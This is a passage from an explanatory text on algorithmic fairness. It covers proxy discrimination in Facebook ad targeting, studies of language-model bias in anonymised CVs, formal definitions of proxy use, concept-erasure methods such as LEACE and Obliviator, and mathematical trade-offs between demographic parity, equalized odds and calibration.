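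Facebook replaced this tool with Special Ad Audiences for housing, credit and employment ads. The new version ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views and postcode, as well as whom they listed as being interested in. It could still use their country, region, profession, field of study and online behaviour.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They built lists of 10,000 people from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, which include each voter's gender and age. They used each tool to create an audience from each list, then showed both audiences the same ad for Google's search engine. Facebook reported the gender and age of the people who saw it.

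When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% of those who saw it through Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained only men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95%, respectively. The all-female result is especially striking because a list with equal numbers of women and men produced a Lookalike audience that was about 70% male. The two tools also reproduced the age of the people on the list to a similar degree.

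Facebook did not report race, so the researchers estimated it indirectly. They used Facebook's own audience estimates to calculate what share of a large group of Black voters, and of a large group of white voters, each audience included:

| List and tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters, Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters, Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
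| White voters, Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters, Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this comparison, the Special Ad audience built from Black voters included Black voters at about five times the rate of white voters, compared with about four times for the Lookalike audience. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 lists for each race, the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed than the Lookalike audiences. These figures cover only North Carolina voters of known race, who were a small part of each audience.

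Sapiezynski and colleagues also acted as an employer seeking people similar to its current staff. They used email addresses to build a list of Facebook employees, created a Special Ad audience from that list, and advertised jobs to it. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%. The settlement allowed the tool to consider profession and field of study, which may explain part of this result.

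The researchers regarded the skew as the natural result of removing a few fields from a system with many correlated ones, and did not accuse Facebook of implementing the tool incorrectly. They also found a skew that arose after the tool had chosen the audience. Within one roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. A separate algorithm decides which members of an audience see each ad, and removing fields from the audience tool does not restrict that algorithm.

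In June 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled with the US Justice Department, which alleged that Special Ad Audiences relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Meta stopped using the tool for housing ads and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum available under the housing law at the time. Meta also built the Variance Reduction System. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this system the first change of its kind to the company's ad delivery.

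According to the Justice Department, Meta's new system reduces differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the users eligible to see a housing ad and those who actually see it. Meta has to measure these differences to reduce them, so the remedy depends on group information that a blind system doesn't use.

### Anonymised CVs

Employers who remove names from CVs usually leave in the applicants' languages and hobbies. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether language models respond to these details. They took 100 real job descriptions from Singapore and used a language model to write one CV for each. They made 40 variants of each CV by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One variant for a Chinese man, for instance, lists Mandarin, a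 robotics club, volunteer electronics repair and building computers. With the originals, this made 4,100 CVs. The variants of each CV had the same qualifications and no names.

The researchers first asked language models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They measured success by the F1 score, which takes account of both wrong guesses and missed members of each group and equals 1 for perfect guesses. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Human volunteers did about as well, with 1.00 and 0.96. The table shows how one model, Gemini 3 Flash, did with less information:

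| Details in the CV | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. But the test always removed languages last, so it does not show that deleting them would be enough to hide ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque or playing in an Indian orchestra could be just as revealing. To identify gender, the model had to combine several weaker clues.

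Tan and colleagues then had 18 language models assess the CVs in two ways. In one test, a model chose between each variant and the original CV, which lacked the added details. In the other, it scored every CV from 1 to 100. Because the qualifications were identical, every group should have done equally well.

Chinese men did best in both tests, with an average rank out of eight of 1.32 in the direct comparisons and 2.25 in the scoring. Indian applicants did worst in the comparisons and Malay women in the scoring. When the models gave no explanations, the gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons. In the scoring test, groups had a top-scoring CV for only about 30% of jobs on average, and the gap was 6.3 points. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow either gap.

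In another test, four of the models compared CVs that differed from the originals only in the languages listed. No job description required a particular language. The version with Mandarin had the highest success rate in all four models, but the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points. Tan and colleagues used deliberately stereotypical details in artificial CVs, so their figures measure how susceptible the models are to these details, not how much discrimination occurs in actual hiring.

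Software can also add a proxy that was not in the applicant's information. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 real job-matching profiles that contained no names, ages, genders or ethnicities. They paired each profile with 40 German or Turkish names, keeping the qualifications the same, and had language models write a German CV for every pair.

The researchers then removed the names and replaced male and female job titles with a common form. A simple classifier that received only the frequencies of the remaining words could still identify the gender of the name. It was right 88% of the time for CVs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 67% for a smaller open model, Qwen 3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The most consistent clue was the word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more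 often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used gendered forms of the same term, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. Ethnicity was much harder to recover, with accuracy between 50% and 57%.

If a woman gives her name to a writing assistant, the CV it writes could therefore still indicate her sex after an employer deletes her name. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt. They did not test hiring decisions, and they caution that being able to recover an applicant's gender is not direct evidence of discrimination.

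### Inference, use and wrongful use

Discussions of proxies often run together three claims:

- Someone could infer the protected attribute from the remaining features.
- The model's decisions depend on such an inference.
- It is wrong for the decisions to depend on it.

The German study shows only that inference is possible. The Facebook study shows that the results differed by group, but a tool that matches people by their online behaviour could produce this pattern without calculating anyone's gender. The Singapore study shows that the added details changed the decisions, but a model could give the same answers whether it valued Mandarin as a skill or inferred that an applicant was Chinese and preferred Chinese applicants.

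Datta and colleagues define "proxy use" to distinguish being able to infer an attribute from using that inference. They imagine a bank that knows its customers' postcodes. People in areas w₁ and w₂ are mostly white, and people in b₁ and b₂ are mostly Black. A bank that lends only in w₁ and w₂ uses the postcode in place of race. If it lends only in w₁ and b₁, perhaps because both are suburbs, it has the same information about race but does not use it.

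A bank could also disguise its use of race. Suppose it offers loans only to keen applicants in the white areas and only to reluctant ones in the Black areas. If half the applicants in each area are keen, the bank makes offers to half of each group. Comparing offer rates would miss the discrimination, because the rates are equal even though the Black applicants who receive offers are those least likely to accept. Datta and colleagues give an example of this kind.

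Their definition splits a program into two parts. The first part calculates an intermediate result U from the inputs, and the second uses U, along with any other inputs it needs, to reach the decision. The program has proxy use of an attribute Z if some such split meets two conditions:

- **Association:** U determines Z, and Z determines U.
- **Influence:** changing U while keeping the other inputs fixed can change the decision.

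For the bank that lends in w₁ and w₂, U is the answer to "Is this a white area?", which meets both conditions if the areas are completely segregated. For the bank that lends in w₁ and b₁, the corresponding question is whether the person lives in either suburb. The answer influences the decision but does not reveal race.

The association has to hold in both directions because almost any large set of features predicts a protected attribute. If predicting the attribute were enough, the full postcode would count as a proxy for race even when the bank used it only to identify suburbs, and by that definition most machine-learning models would use proxies.

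Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues also define degrees of association and influence. The strength of the association is

d(U, Z) = 1 − (H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)) / H(U, Z)

where H(U|Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains when Z is known, H(Z|U) is the reverse, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The value is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if U and Z are independent. The influence is the probability that the decision changes when the program replaces a person's U with that of someone chosen at random. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

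For two groups of equal size, a proxy that identifies a person's group correctly 90% of the time has an association with group of only 1 − 0.938/1.469 = 0.36. If the program accepts exactly the people the proxy places in one group, the proxy's influence is 0.5, because replacing its value at random reverses the decision half the time. An auditor who set the association threshold ε at 0.5 would therefore miss a program that based every decision on a 90% accurate guess at the applicant's group.

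The definition also depends on how a program carries out its calculation. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- Direct use of the attribute counts as proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it does not remove the proxy use.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
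- A program whose inputs are independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

An auditor therefore needs access to the program's internal steps. The researchers' software can search for proxy use in decision trees, random forests and linear models, but they left deep neural networks to future work. It can also miss cases where many weak proxies have a large effect only in combination. Gemini 3 Flash identified gender in the Singapore CVs by combining clues, so a hiring model that did the same would be difficult to check with this method.

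*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that does not require the program's code. For each person the model rejects, the test generates up to 100 altered profiles that the model would accept. A second classifier predicts the gender of each profile. In an income-prediction task that excluded gender and marital status, this classifier often classified the altered profiles of rejected women as male but seldom classified those of rejected men as female. For the most accurate model, these two rates differed by about 70 percentage points.

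Cornacchia and colleagues treat such a difference as a warning sign of discrimination, but it does not prove that the model infers gender. Longer working hours could make a high income more likely and also make a profile look more male, so a model that used hours only because they help predict income could also fail the test.

### When a correlated feature is a good reason

Datta and colleagues leave the separate judgement of whether a particular proxy use is wrong to people with the relevant expertise. They give two examples from models trained without gender. In a decision tree for Japanese credit applications, the first question was whether the applicant was jobless. The answer was more closely associated with gender than the final decision was, but a lender could defend the question because unemployment affects the ability to repay. In a tree that predicted income, the first question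 was about relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". The researchers expected most people to consider this use inappropriate for a loan.

A useful test is whether the feature predicts the outcome among people in the same group. The 90% accurate proxy in the earlier example did not, so it helped the model only by revealing the group. Years of experience would usually help predict performance among women and among men separately. An employer can then give a reason for using experience that does not depend on anyone's sex.

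A blind model may still give a legitimate feature too much weight. Suppose a company trains a model to predict supervisors' ratings, and each year of experience truly adds 1 point. The supervisors also give men 2 extra points for no good reason. Men and women are equally numerous, men have 2 more years of experience on average, and the variance of experience within each sex is 1. A linear regression without sex gives each year a weight of

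1 + 2 × 0.5/2 = 1.5

where 0.5 is the covariance between experience and being male, and 2 is the total variance of experience. The extra half point per year is part of the supervisors' bias towards men, which the model has attributed to experience.

The average predicted gap between men and women is therefore 3 points, although the difference in experience justifies only 2. If the company trained the model with sex as an input, the regression would give experience its correct weight of 1. The company could then enter the same sex for every applicant when using the model. This version would also pass the flip test, with a predicted gap of 2 points. In this example, hiding the attribute during training makes the model less fair than hiding it only when making decisions.

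The method removes the supervisors' bias only because the example assumes the bias is a fixed bonus for men. If supervisors also undervalued women's experience, the outcome data would distort the estimated value of a year of experience. A feature can therefore predict the recorded outcome within each group and still not be legitimate.

In the Singapore study, Tan and colleagues accept that membership of a robotics club may indicate a relevant skill. They doubt that relevance explains all their results, because the ethnic groups ranked in much the same order whether an occupation was dominated by men, dominated by women or balanced. Mandarin also had an advantage when nothing else differed. An employer might still value Mandarin for dealing with customers, but would need to justify this for the particular job.

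People may also misjudge which features are safe to use. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite research in which people could assess whether a feature was relevant to a decision but were poor at predicting its effect on outcomes.

### What it costs to remove proxies

Cornacchia and colleagues measured the effect of removing proxies as well as protected attributes when predicting whether a person in US census data earned at least $50,000. One version of the data omitted gender and marital status, leaving 13 features. The other also omitted age, race and every feature whose correlation with a protected attribute exceeded 0.35, leaving six.

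Accuracy fell for all seven standard types of model, by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 83.8%. A separate classifier could still infer gender fairly well from the six remaining features. Given a random man and a random woman, it had an 80% chance of rating the man as more likely to be male, compared with 94% before the other features were removed.

Removing the correlated features reduced accuracy for all seven models. It narrowed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates in four of them but widened it in the other three, so it did not reliably make the results fairer.

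Datta and colleagues try to remove less. Their repair method finds an intermediate result that exceeds the chosen limits on association and influence, then replaces part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least. In the income-prediction tree, it kept the question about relationship status and removed a later question about education. This reduced the influence of relationship status enough to satisfy the limits while leaving most of the tree unchanged. The repaired tree still uses relationship status, so the limits determine how much proxy use remains. Stricter limits generally reduce accuracy more.

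Deleting features is even less practical for text. An employer who wanted to hide gender in the German CVs would have to standardise ordinary words for "specialist", and other words might still reveal it. Developers have therefore also tried leaving the text unchanged and removing information about gender from the network's internal features.

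## Can a protected attribute be erased from inside a network?

A network that reads a CV converts it into a list of numbers, called internal features, and computes a score from them. In the filtered model, the developers change these features so that nobody can predict the protected attribute from them, which researchers call concept erasure. If erasure succeeds, proxies such as the word *Fachkraft* can stay in the CV, because the later stages receive only the changed features and cannot extract information that those features do not contain. Erasure methods differ in which kinds of predictors they prevent from recovering the attribute.

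### Erasure against linear predictors

A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess if and only if every feature has the same average in every group. A predictor beats the guess if it has a lower expected loss under at least one convex loss function, such as squared error or the logistic loss that developers often use to train classifiers.

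The proof replaces each person's features with their group's average. With a convex loss, this cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. But if the group averages are equal, everyone now has the same features, so the predictor must make the same prediction for everyone.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It needs no training, only a formula:

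r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is one person's features and μ is the average over everyone. W rescales the features to make them uncorrelated and equally variable, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the formula removes at most one dimension from a space that often has hundreds.

A nonlinear predictor may still succeed. Suppose a network gives each applicant two features, and the two sexes are equally common:

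| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the women | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The other women | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half of the men | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| The other men | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both features average 0 in both groups, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear predictor trained with logistic loss gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. Yet the product of the features identifies everyone's sex. Even a linear score with a chosen threshold can reveal something, since guessing "woman" when the features add up to more than 1, and "man" otherwise, is right for three quarters of the applicants. This does not contradict the theorem, because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

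Real features behave similarly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to features that four image networks computed from face photographs. Each predictor's score was how often it ranked a random person with an attribute above a random person without it; guessing would score 50%. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear predictor scored exactly 50%. On new photographs, linear predictors averaged 54–55% and small neural networks 86–90%.

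### What perfect erasure must remove

To rule out every predictor, the erased features must be statistically independent of the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this perfect erasure and writes it as I(Z;A) = 0, where A is the attribute, Z is the features after erasure and I is mutual information. If X is the original features, I(Z;X) measures how much information about them survives. Under perfect erasure, its upper limit is

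I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about a person's original features that remains when their group is known. The limit follows in one line:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A)

The first step holds because the eraser receives only X, so Z can depend on A only through X. The second step holds because I(Z;A) is zero.

The analysis assumes that the number of possible feature lists is finite and larger than the number of groups. It also assumes that no list occurs in two groups, so the original features identify the group exactly. In that case H(X|A) = H(X) − H(A), and perfect erasure must remove at least H(A) bits of information, which is one bit for two groups of equal size.

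Suppose there are four equally common kinds of applicant: strong women, weak women, strong men and weak men. The original features identify the kind, which takes two bits, and at most one bit can survive once sex is erased. An eraser reaches this limit if it gives all strong applicants one feature value and all weak applicants another. Another eraser also reaches it by giving strong women and weak men one value, and weak women and strong men the other. The second eraser's output carries just as much information about X but is useless for hiring. Reaching the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that a hiring model can use the information that survives.

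An eraser that always treats the same features in the same way can reach the limit only if the groups' distributions are permutations of each other. This means that each group has the same number of possible feature lists, with the same set of probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats the limit as out of reach for other distributions, but an eraser that uses randomness can still attain it. Suppose women have two possible lists with probabilities of 50% each, and men have two with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The eraser can use three output values with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% in both groups:

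- One of the women's lists always becomes the first value. The other becomes the second value four times in five and the third value otherwise.
- The men's common list becomes the first value five times in nine and the second value otherwise. Their rare list always becomes the third value.

The output is independent of sex, and anyone who knows both the output and the person's sex can work out the original list, so I(Z;X) equals H(X|A).

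In practice, the eraser also requires the probability of each list in each group. The researchers had to estimate these probabilities from samples when they erased religion from GPT-4's features for online comments. Their method left much less information about religion than the others they tested, and kept about as much other information as the other nonlinear methods.

### Obliviator and the cost of nonlinear erasure

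Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to make the features independent of the attribute by training. Their method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly smooth functions of the features correlate with functions of the attribute. In the example with two features, one such function is the product of the two, which correlates perfectly with sex. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent.

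Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. A small network transforms the features to lower their HSIC with the attribute, while keeping them dependent on the original features. If the developers have labels for the task, such as each person's profession, the network also keeps the features dependent on those.
2. A separate calculation rearranges the features so that the next round can preserve useful information more easily. It uses only functions that are uncorrelated with the attribute.

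Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Before erasure, predictors identified gender from the features of the language model BERT 99.4% of the time. Obliviator reduced this to about 54%, the accuracy of always guessing "man". On this dataset and two others, the best earlier methods left accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing.

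The cost depends on how closely the attribute is tied to the task. In another test, Akbari and colleagues used tweets labelled as happy or sad, in African-American or Standard American English, and treated the dialect as a sign of the writer's race. They varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English from 50% to 80%, with the reverse shares for sad tweets. The table shows how accurately a classifier identified the sentiment before erasure, and after erasure had reduced accuracy on race to 55%:

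| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | After erasure | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 6.0 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 11.4 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 14.6 |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence that Obliviator tries to remove. But perfect erasure would limit accuracy even without this bias. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, then at the 80% skew, 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% in the other. A classifier that receives perfectly erased features must label the same share of tweets happy in both dialects. Its error rates on the two dialects therefore add up to at least 60%, so its accuracy on data with this skew cannot exceed 70%.

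Obliviator's trade-off is not the best possible one. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to erase the attribute and another to reconstruct the original features from the erased features and the attribute. Because the second network receives the attribute separately, the erased features need to carry only the remaining information. On the BERT biographies, with gender accuracy at about 56% for every method, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession was:

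- about 74% with the new method, which used no profession labels;
- about 61% with Obliviator when it used profession labels;
- about 56% with Obliviator when it did not.

How much useful information survives erasure also depends on the features. When Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator to features from newer language models, it preserved more information about profession. They conclude that the trade-off reflects how a particular model stores the information, not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession.

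Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased features are exactly independent of the attribute, then I(Z;X) = H(X|A), the upper limit for perfect erasure. The proof assumes the original features combine the attribute with other information independent of it. Biographies are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, because some professions employ more women than others. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will achieve perfect reconstruction or exact independence.

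### Networks that cannot erase anything

Some networks cannot remove any information about the attribute. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, consider networks made of ordinary layers, each of which ends by applying a nonlinear function σ. They assume that the network uses no randomness, calculates with unlimited precision, and has a σ that never gives two different numbers the same output. The functions tanh and sigmoid meet this last condition, but ReLU does not, since it turns every negative number into zero. Their theorem states that for every layer i, with features Zᵢ,

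I(Zᵢ;A) = I(X;A)

The proof treats each layer as a one-to-one function, so different inputs always produce different outputs. Such a function is reversible in principle, so its output contains exactly as much information about the attribute as its input.

However, a one-to-one σ alone does not make the whole layer one-to-one. A layer that gives recorded sex a weight of zero discards it, whatever σ is. A layer that only adds two scores gives the same result for scores of 1 and 4 as for 2 and 3. So the theorem also requires that the weights never merge two different inputs in the data. For a finite set of inputs, almost every choice of weights meets this condition, so ordinary training is unlikely to erase an attribute exactly. But a deterministic function can erase one if it merges the right inputs, like the eraser that gives all strong applicants the same value.

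Cerrato and colleagues list other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. A network can add random noise or round its features to a few possible values. Ordinary computers also round numbers, because they store them with limited precision.

They then tested eight methods on six datasets, including records of loans and reoffending. For each method, they varied how much weight training gave to fairness. Automated software then searched for the classifier that best predicted the protected attribute from the resulting features. This took about 225,000 training runs for the models and 110,000 for the classifiers.

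| | Methods | Could the classifiers still predict the attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Random or rounded features | BinaryMI, DetBinaryMI, VFAE, ICVAE | Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when fairness had a high weight |
| Neither | DebiasClassifier, NVP, LFR, Deep Domain Confusion | Accuracy stayed well above guessing at many or all weights |

DetBinaryMI, which uses rounding but no randomness, shows that a deterministic method can do well. A version of DebiasClassifier with ReLU did not consistently remove the attribute either, although the theorem does not apply to it. Erasure is therefore possible when the theorem does not apply, but training may still fail to achieve it.

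The eight methods differed much less in how fairly they made decisions. On the reoffending data, DebiasClassifier made fair decisions from features that still revealed the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when the outcome is correlated with the attribute, a weak final classifier can look fair simply because it predicts the outcome poorly. Another developer given the same features could train a stronger classifier that used the attribute.

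### Erased overall, but not among people with the same outcome

Erasing an attribute across a whole population can still leave it recoverable among people with the same outcome. Erasure can also rule out a score that reveals nothing about the attribute beyond what the outcome reveals. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men in an applicant pool are suitable for a job, and a linear score is 1 for suitable applicants and 0 for everyone else. LEACE does not allow this score because its average is 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men.

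One way to make the averages equal is to subtract 0.4 from every woman's score:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Men | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Among suitable applicants, the score now identifies everyone's sex, and every suitable woman scores below every suitable man.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict holds generally when an outcome and an attribute each have two values and are associated. If LEACE has made the groups' overall averages equal, a linear score that is informative about the outcome, meaning its average differs between the two outcomes, cannot also have equal group averages among people with the same outcome. Perfect erasure has the same problem, because features that are independent of the attribute but still informative about the outcome must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same outcome.

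He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The outcome was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The table gives the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

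| | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube, all patients | 93.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Detecting a tube, same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear predictor | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |

After LEACE, a predictor could still detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 77.1%, so the features revealed something beyond the diagnosis. An auditor who compared only the scores across all patients might miss this. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could detect a tube with a score of 88.6%. Predictors trained to detect a tube from the features alone scored lower, at 80.4%, as did the outputs of a neural network trained to diagnose a collapsed lung, at 88.0%.

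Most of this remaining leakage was nonlinear, so the theorem about linear scores does not explain it. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the same images they tested, a linear predictor of the attribute that was given the diagnosis scored 56% and 53% in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 50% and 48% after TC-LEACE. The main benefit of TC-LEACE was that linear predictors could still diagnose a collapsed lung well. It gave little protection against nonlinear predictors and, by design, left the attribute as predictable as it is from the diagnosis alone.

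The choice between the two methods matters most when the outcome and the attribute are strongly associated. Most of the 85 pairs of attributes in the face photographs were only weakly associated, and the advantage of TC-LEACE for linear predictors was not statistically significant across all pairs. An employer would also need to know which past applicants were suitable to fit TC-LEACE.

### What a failed probe shows

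Researchers usually check erasure with a probe, a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the features after erasure. If the probe does better than guessing on enough new data, the features still contain information about the attribute. If it fails, a different probe might still succeed.

When Akbari and colleagues tried to erase gender with a single network instead of repeated rounds, their neural-network probes did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. After they reduced the number of features, the neural networks matched the support vector machine's accuracy. The information about gender had still been there, but in a form that the neural networks had trouble learning to use. The researchers therefore tested each erasure method with ten probes and reported the result from the most accurate one.

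Because of how the LEACE eraser works, a linear probe trained with logistic loss never does better than guessing when tested on the data used to fit the eraser. Its failure is therefore not evidence that other predictors would fail.

A theorem covers a whole class of predictors, including untested ones, but only under its assumptions. LEACE's guarantee covers every linear predictor for the population in which the groups' averages are equal. On new photographs the averages no longer matched exactly, so linear predictors could score 54–55%. Independence would rule out every predictor, but developers have only a finite sample to judge whether they have achieved it. Obliviator estimates HSIC from such a sample and also approximates the functions it searches.

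Theorems can also show that information about the attribute remains when every probe fails to find it. If a one-to-one network gives all women a feature value of 0.50000 and all men 0.50001, a probe may not learn to use the difference, but the attribute is still fully recoverable.

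## If a representation carries no group information, are the decisions fair?

If the erasure succeeds, the features that the filtered model computes from each CV contain no information about the applicant's sex. Its decisions then automatically satisfy one criterion of group fairness, but usually violate the others. They satisfy demographic parity if the features have the same distribution in each group overall (marginal invariance), and equalized odds if the distributions match among people with the same true outcome (class-conditional invariance).

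### What each form of invariance guarantees

The model's second stage turns the features, Z, into a score, and the company shortlists everyone whose score reaches a threshold. S is the set of feature values that get a person shortlisted.

Under marginal invariance, a woman's features are as likely to fall in S as a man's:

P(Z in S | woman) = P(Z in S | man)

These two probabilities are the share of women who are shortlisted and the share of men who are, so the decisions satisfy demographic parity. The argument works for any set S, so it also works for any second stage and any threshold that don't use the applicant's sex.

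Under class-conditional invariance, the same equation holds separately among suitable and unsuitable applicants. Groups therefore have equal true positive rates (among the suitable) and equal false positive rates (among the unsuitable), which together are called equalized odds.

Decisions can be fair even when the scores and features carry group information. Parikh and colleagues point out that a company can choose a threshold at which the two groups' selection rates happen to match, even though their scores and features have different distributions. Requiring invariant features is therefore stricter than requiring fair decisions, and it may reduce accuracy more.

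### The price of equal selection rates

If the groups differ in their share of suitable people, demographic parity forces the company to make mistakes. Let π_w and π_m be the shares of women and men who are suitable, and let e_w and e_m be the error rates for each group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any decisions that satisfy demographic parity have

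e_w + e_m ≥ |π_w − π_m|

To prove this, suppose the company shortlists the same share p of each group, and let π be the share of a group that is suitable. If p is larger than π, the company must have shortlisted some unsuitable people, and if p is smaller, it must have left out some suitable ones. The group's error rate is therefore at least |p − π|, and the two groups' error rates add up to at least |p − π_w| + |p − π_m|. This sum is at least |π_w − π_m|, because the distances from p to two numbers always add up to at least the distance between them.

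For example, suppose 50 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men are suitable, as in the shortlisting example at the start. Even if the company knows exactly who is suitable, it must make at least 25 errors when it shortlists equal numbers:

| Shortlisted from each group | Suitable women rejected | Unsuitable men shortlisted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 35 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

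The company can choose which group bears the errors, but at least one group must have an error rate of 12.5% or more. The bound doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. If 900 of 1,000 applicants were women, the company could shortlist half of each group and be wrong about only 2.5% of all applicants, but it would be wrong about 25% of the men.

When parity is only approximate, the minimum falls by the size of the remaining gap between selection rates. If the company's selection rates may differ by 10 percentage points, the error rates in this example must add up to at least 15%.

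*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups, as an alternative that still allows a perfect predictor. Zhao and Gordon prove that invariant features help bring the error rates closer if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar. However, groups with equal error rates can have very different kinds of errors. With 200 women and 200 men in the same proportions, the company could shortlist 75 of each. It would reject 25 suitable women and shortlist 25 unsuitable men, so both error rates would be 12.5%, but every error would disadvantage a woman or favour a man.

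In the last row of the table, 25 unsuitable men reach the shortlist but no unsuitable women do. For this to happen, the first stage has to give some unsuitable men the same features as suitable women, and give unsuitable women different features. It therefore has to use sex, or proxies for it, to produce features that carry no information about sex.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a company's decisions satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f in both groups. The company then shortlists this share of a group:

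πt + (1 − π)f = f + π(t − f)

If π differs between the groups, their selection rates can be equal only if t = f, in which case a suitable applicant is no more likely to be selected than an unsuitable one. So when there are two possible outcomes and their rates differ between groups, no useful decision rule can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

Marginal invariance also conflicts with calibration by group whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. If a score is calibrated by group, its average within each group equals that group's outcome rate. Marginal invariance gives both groups the same average score, so the averages cannot match outcome rates of 50% for women and 25% for men.

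Class-conditional invariance conflicts with calibration for another reason. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant with score r is suitable are

π/(1 − π) × P(r | suitable)/P(r | unsuitable)

Class-conditional invariance makes the second ratio the same for women and men. The first ratio is 1 for women and 1/3 for men, so at the same score, a woman's odds are three times a man's. In the original example, the true positive rate was 80% and the false positive rate 20%, so the second ratio for a shortlisted applicant is 4. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 for women and 4 to 3 for men, which match the probabilities of 80% and 57% in that example. The difference disappears only if the score fully determines the outcome.

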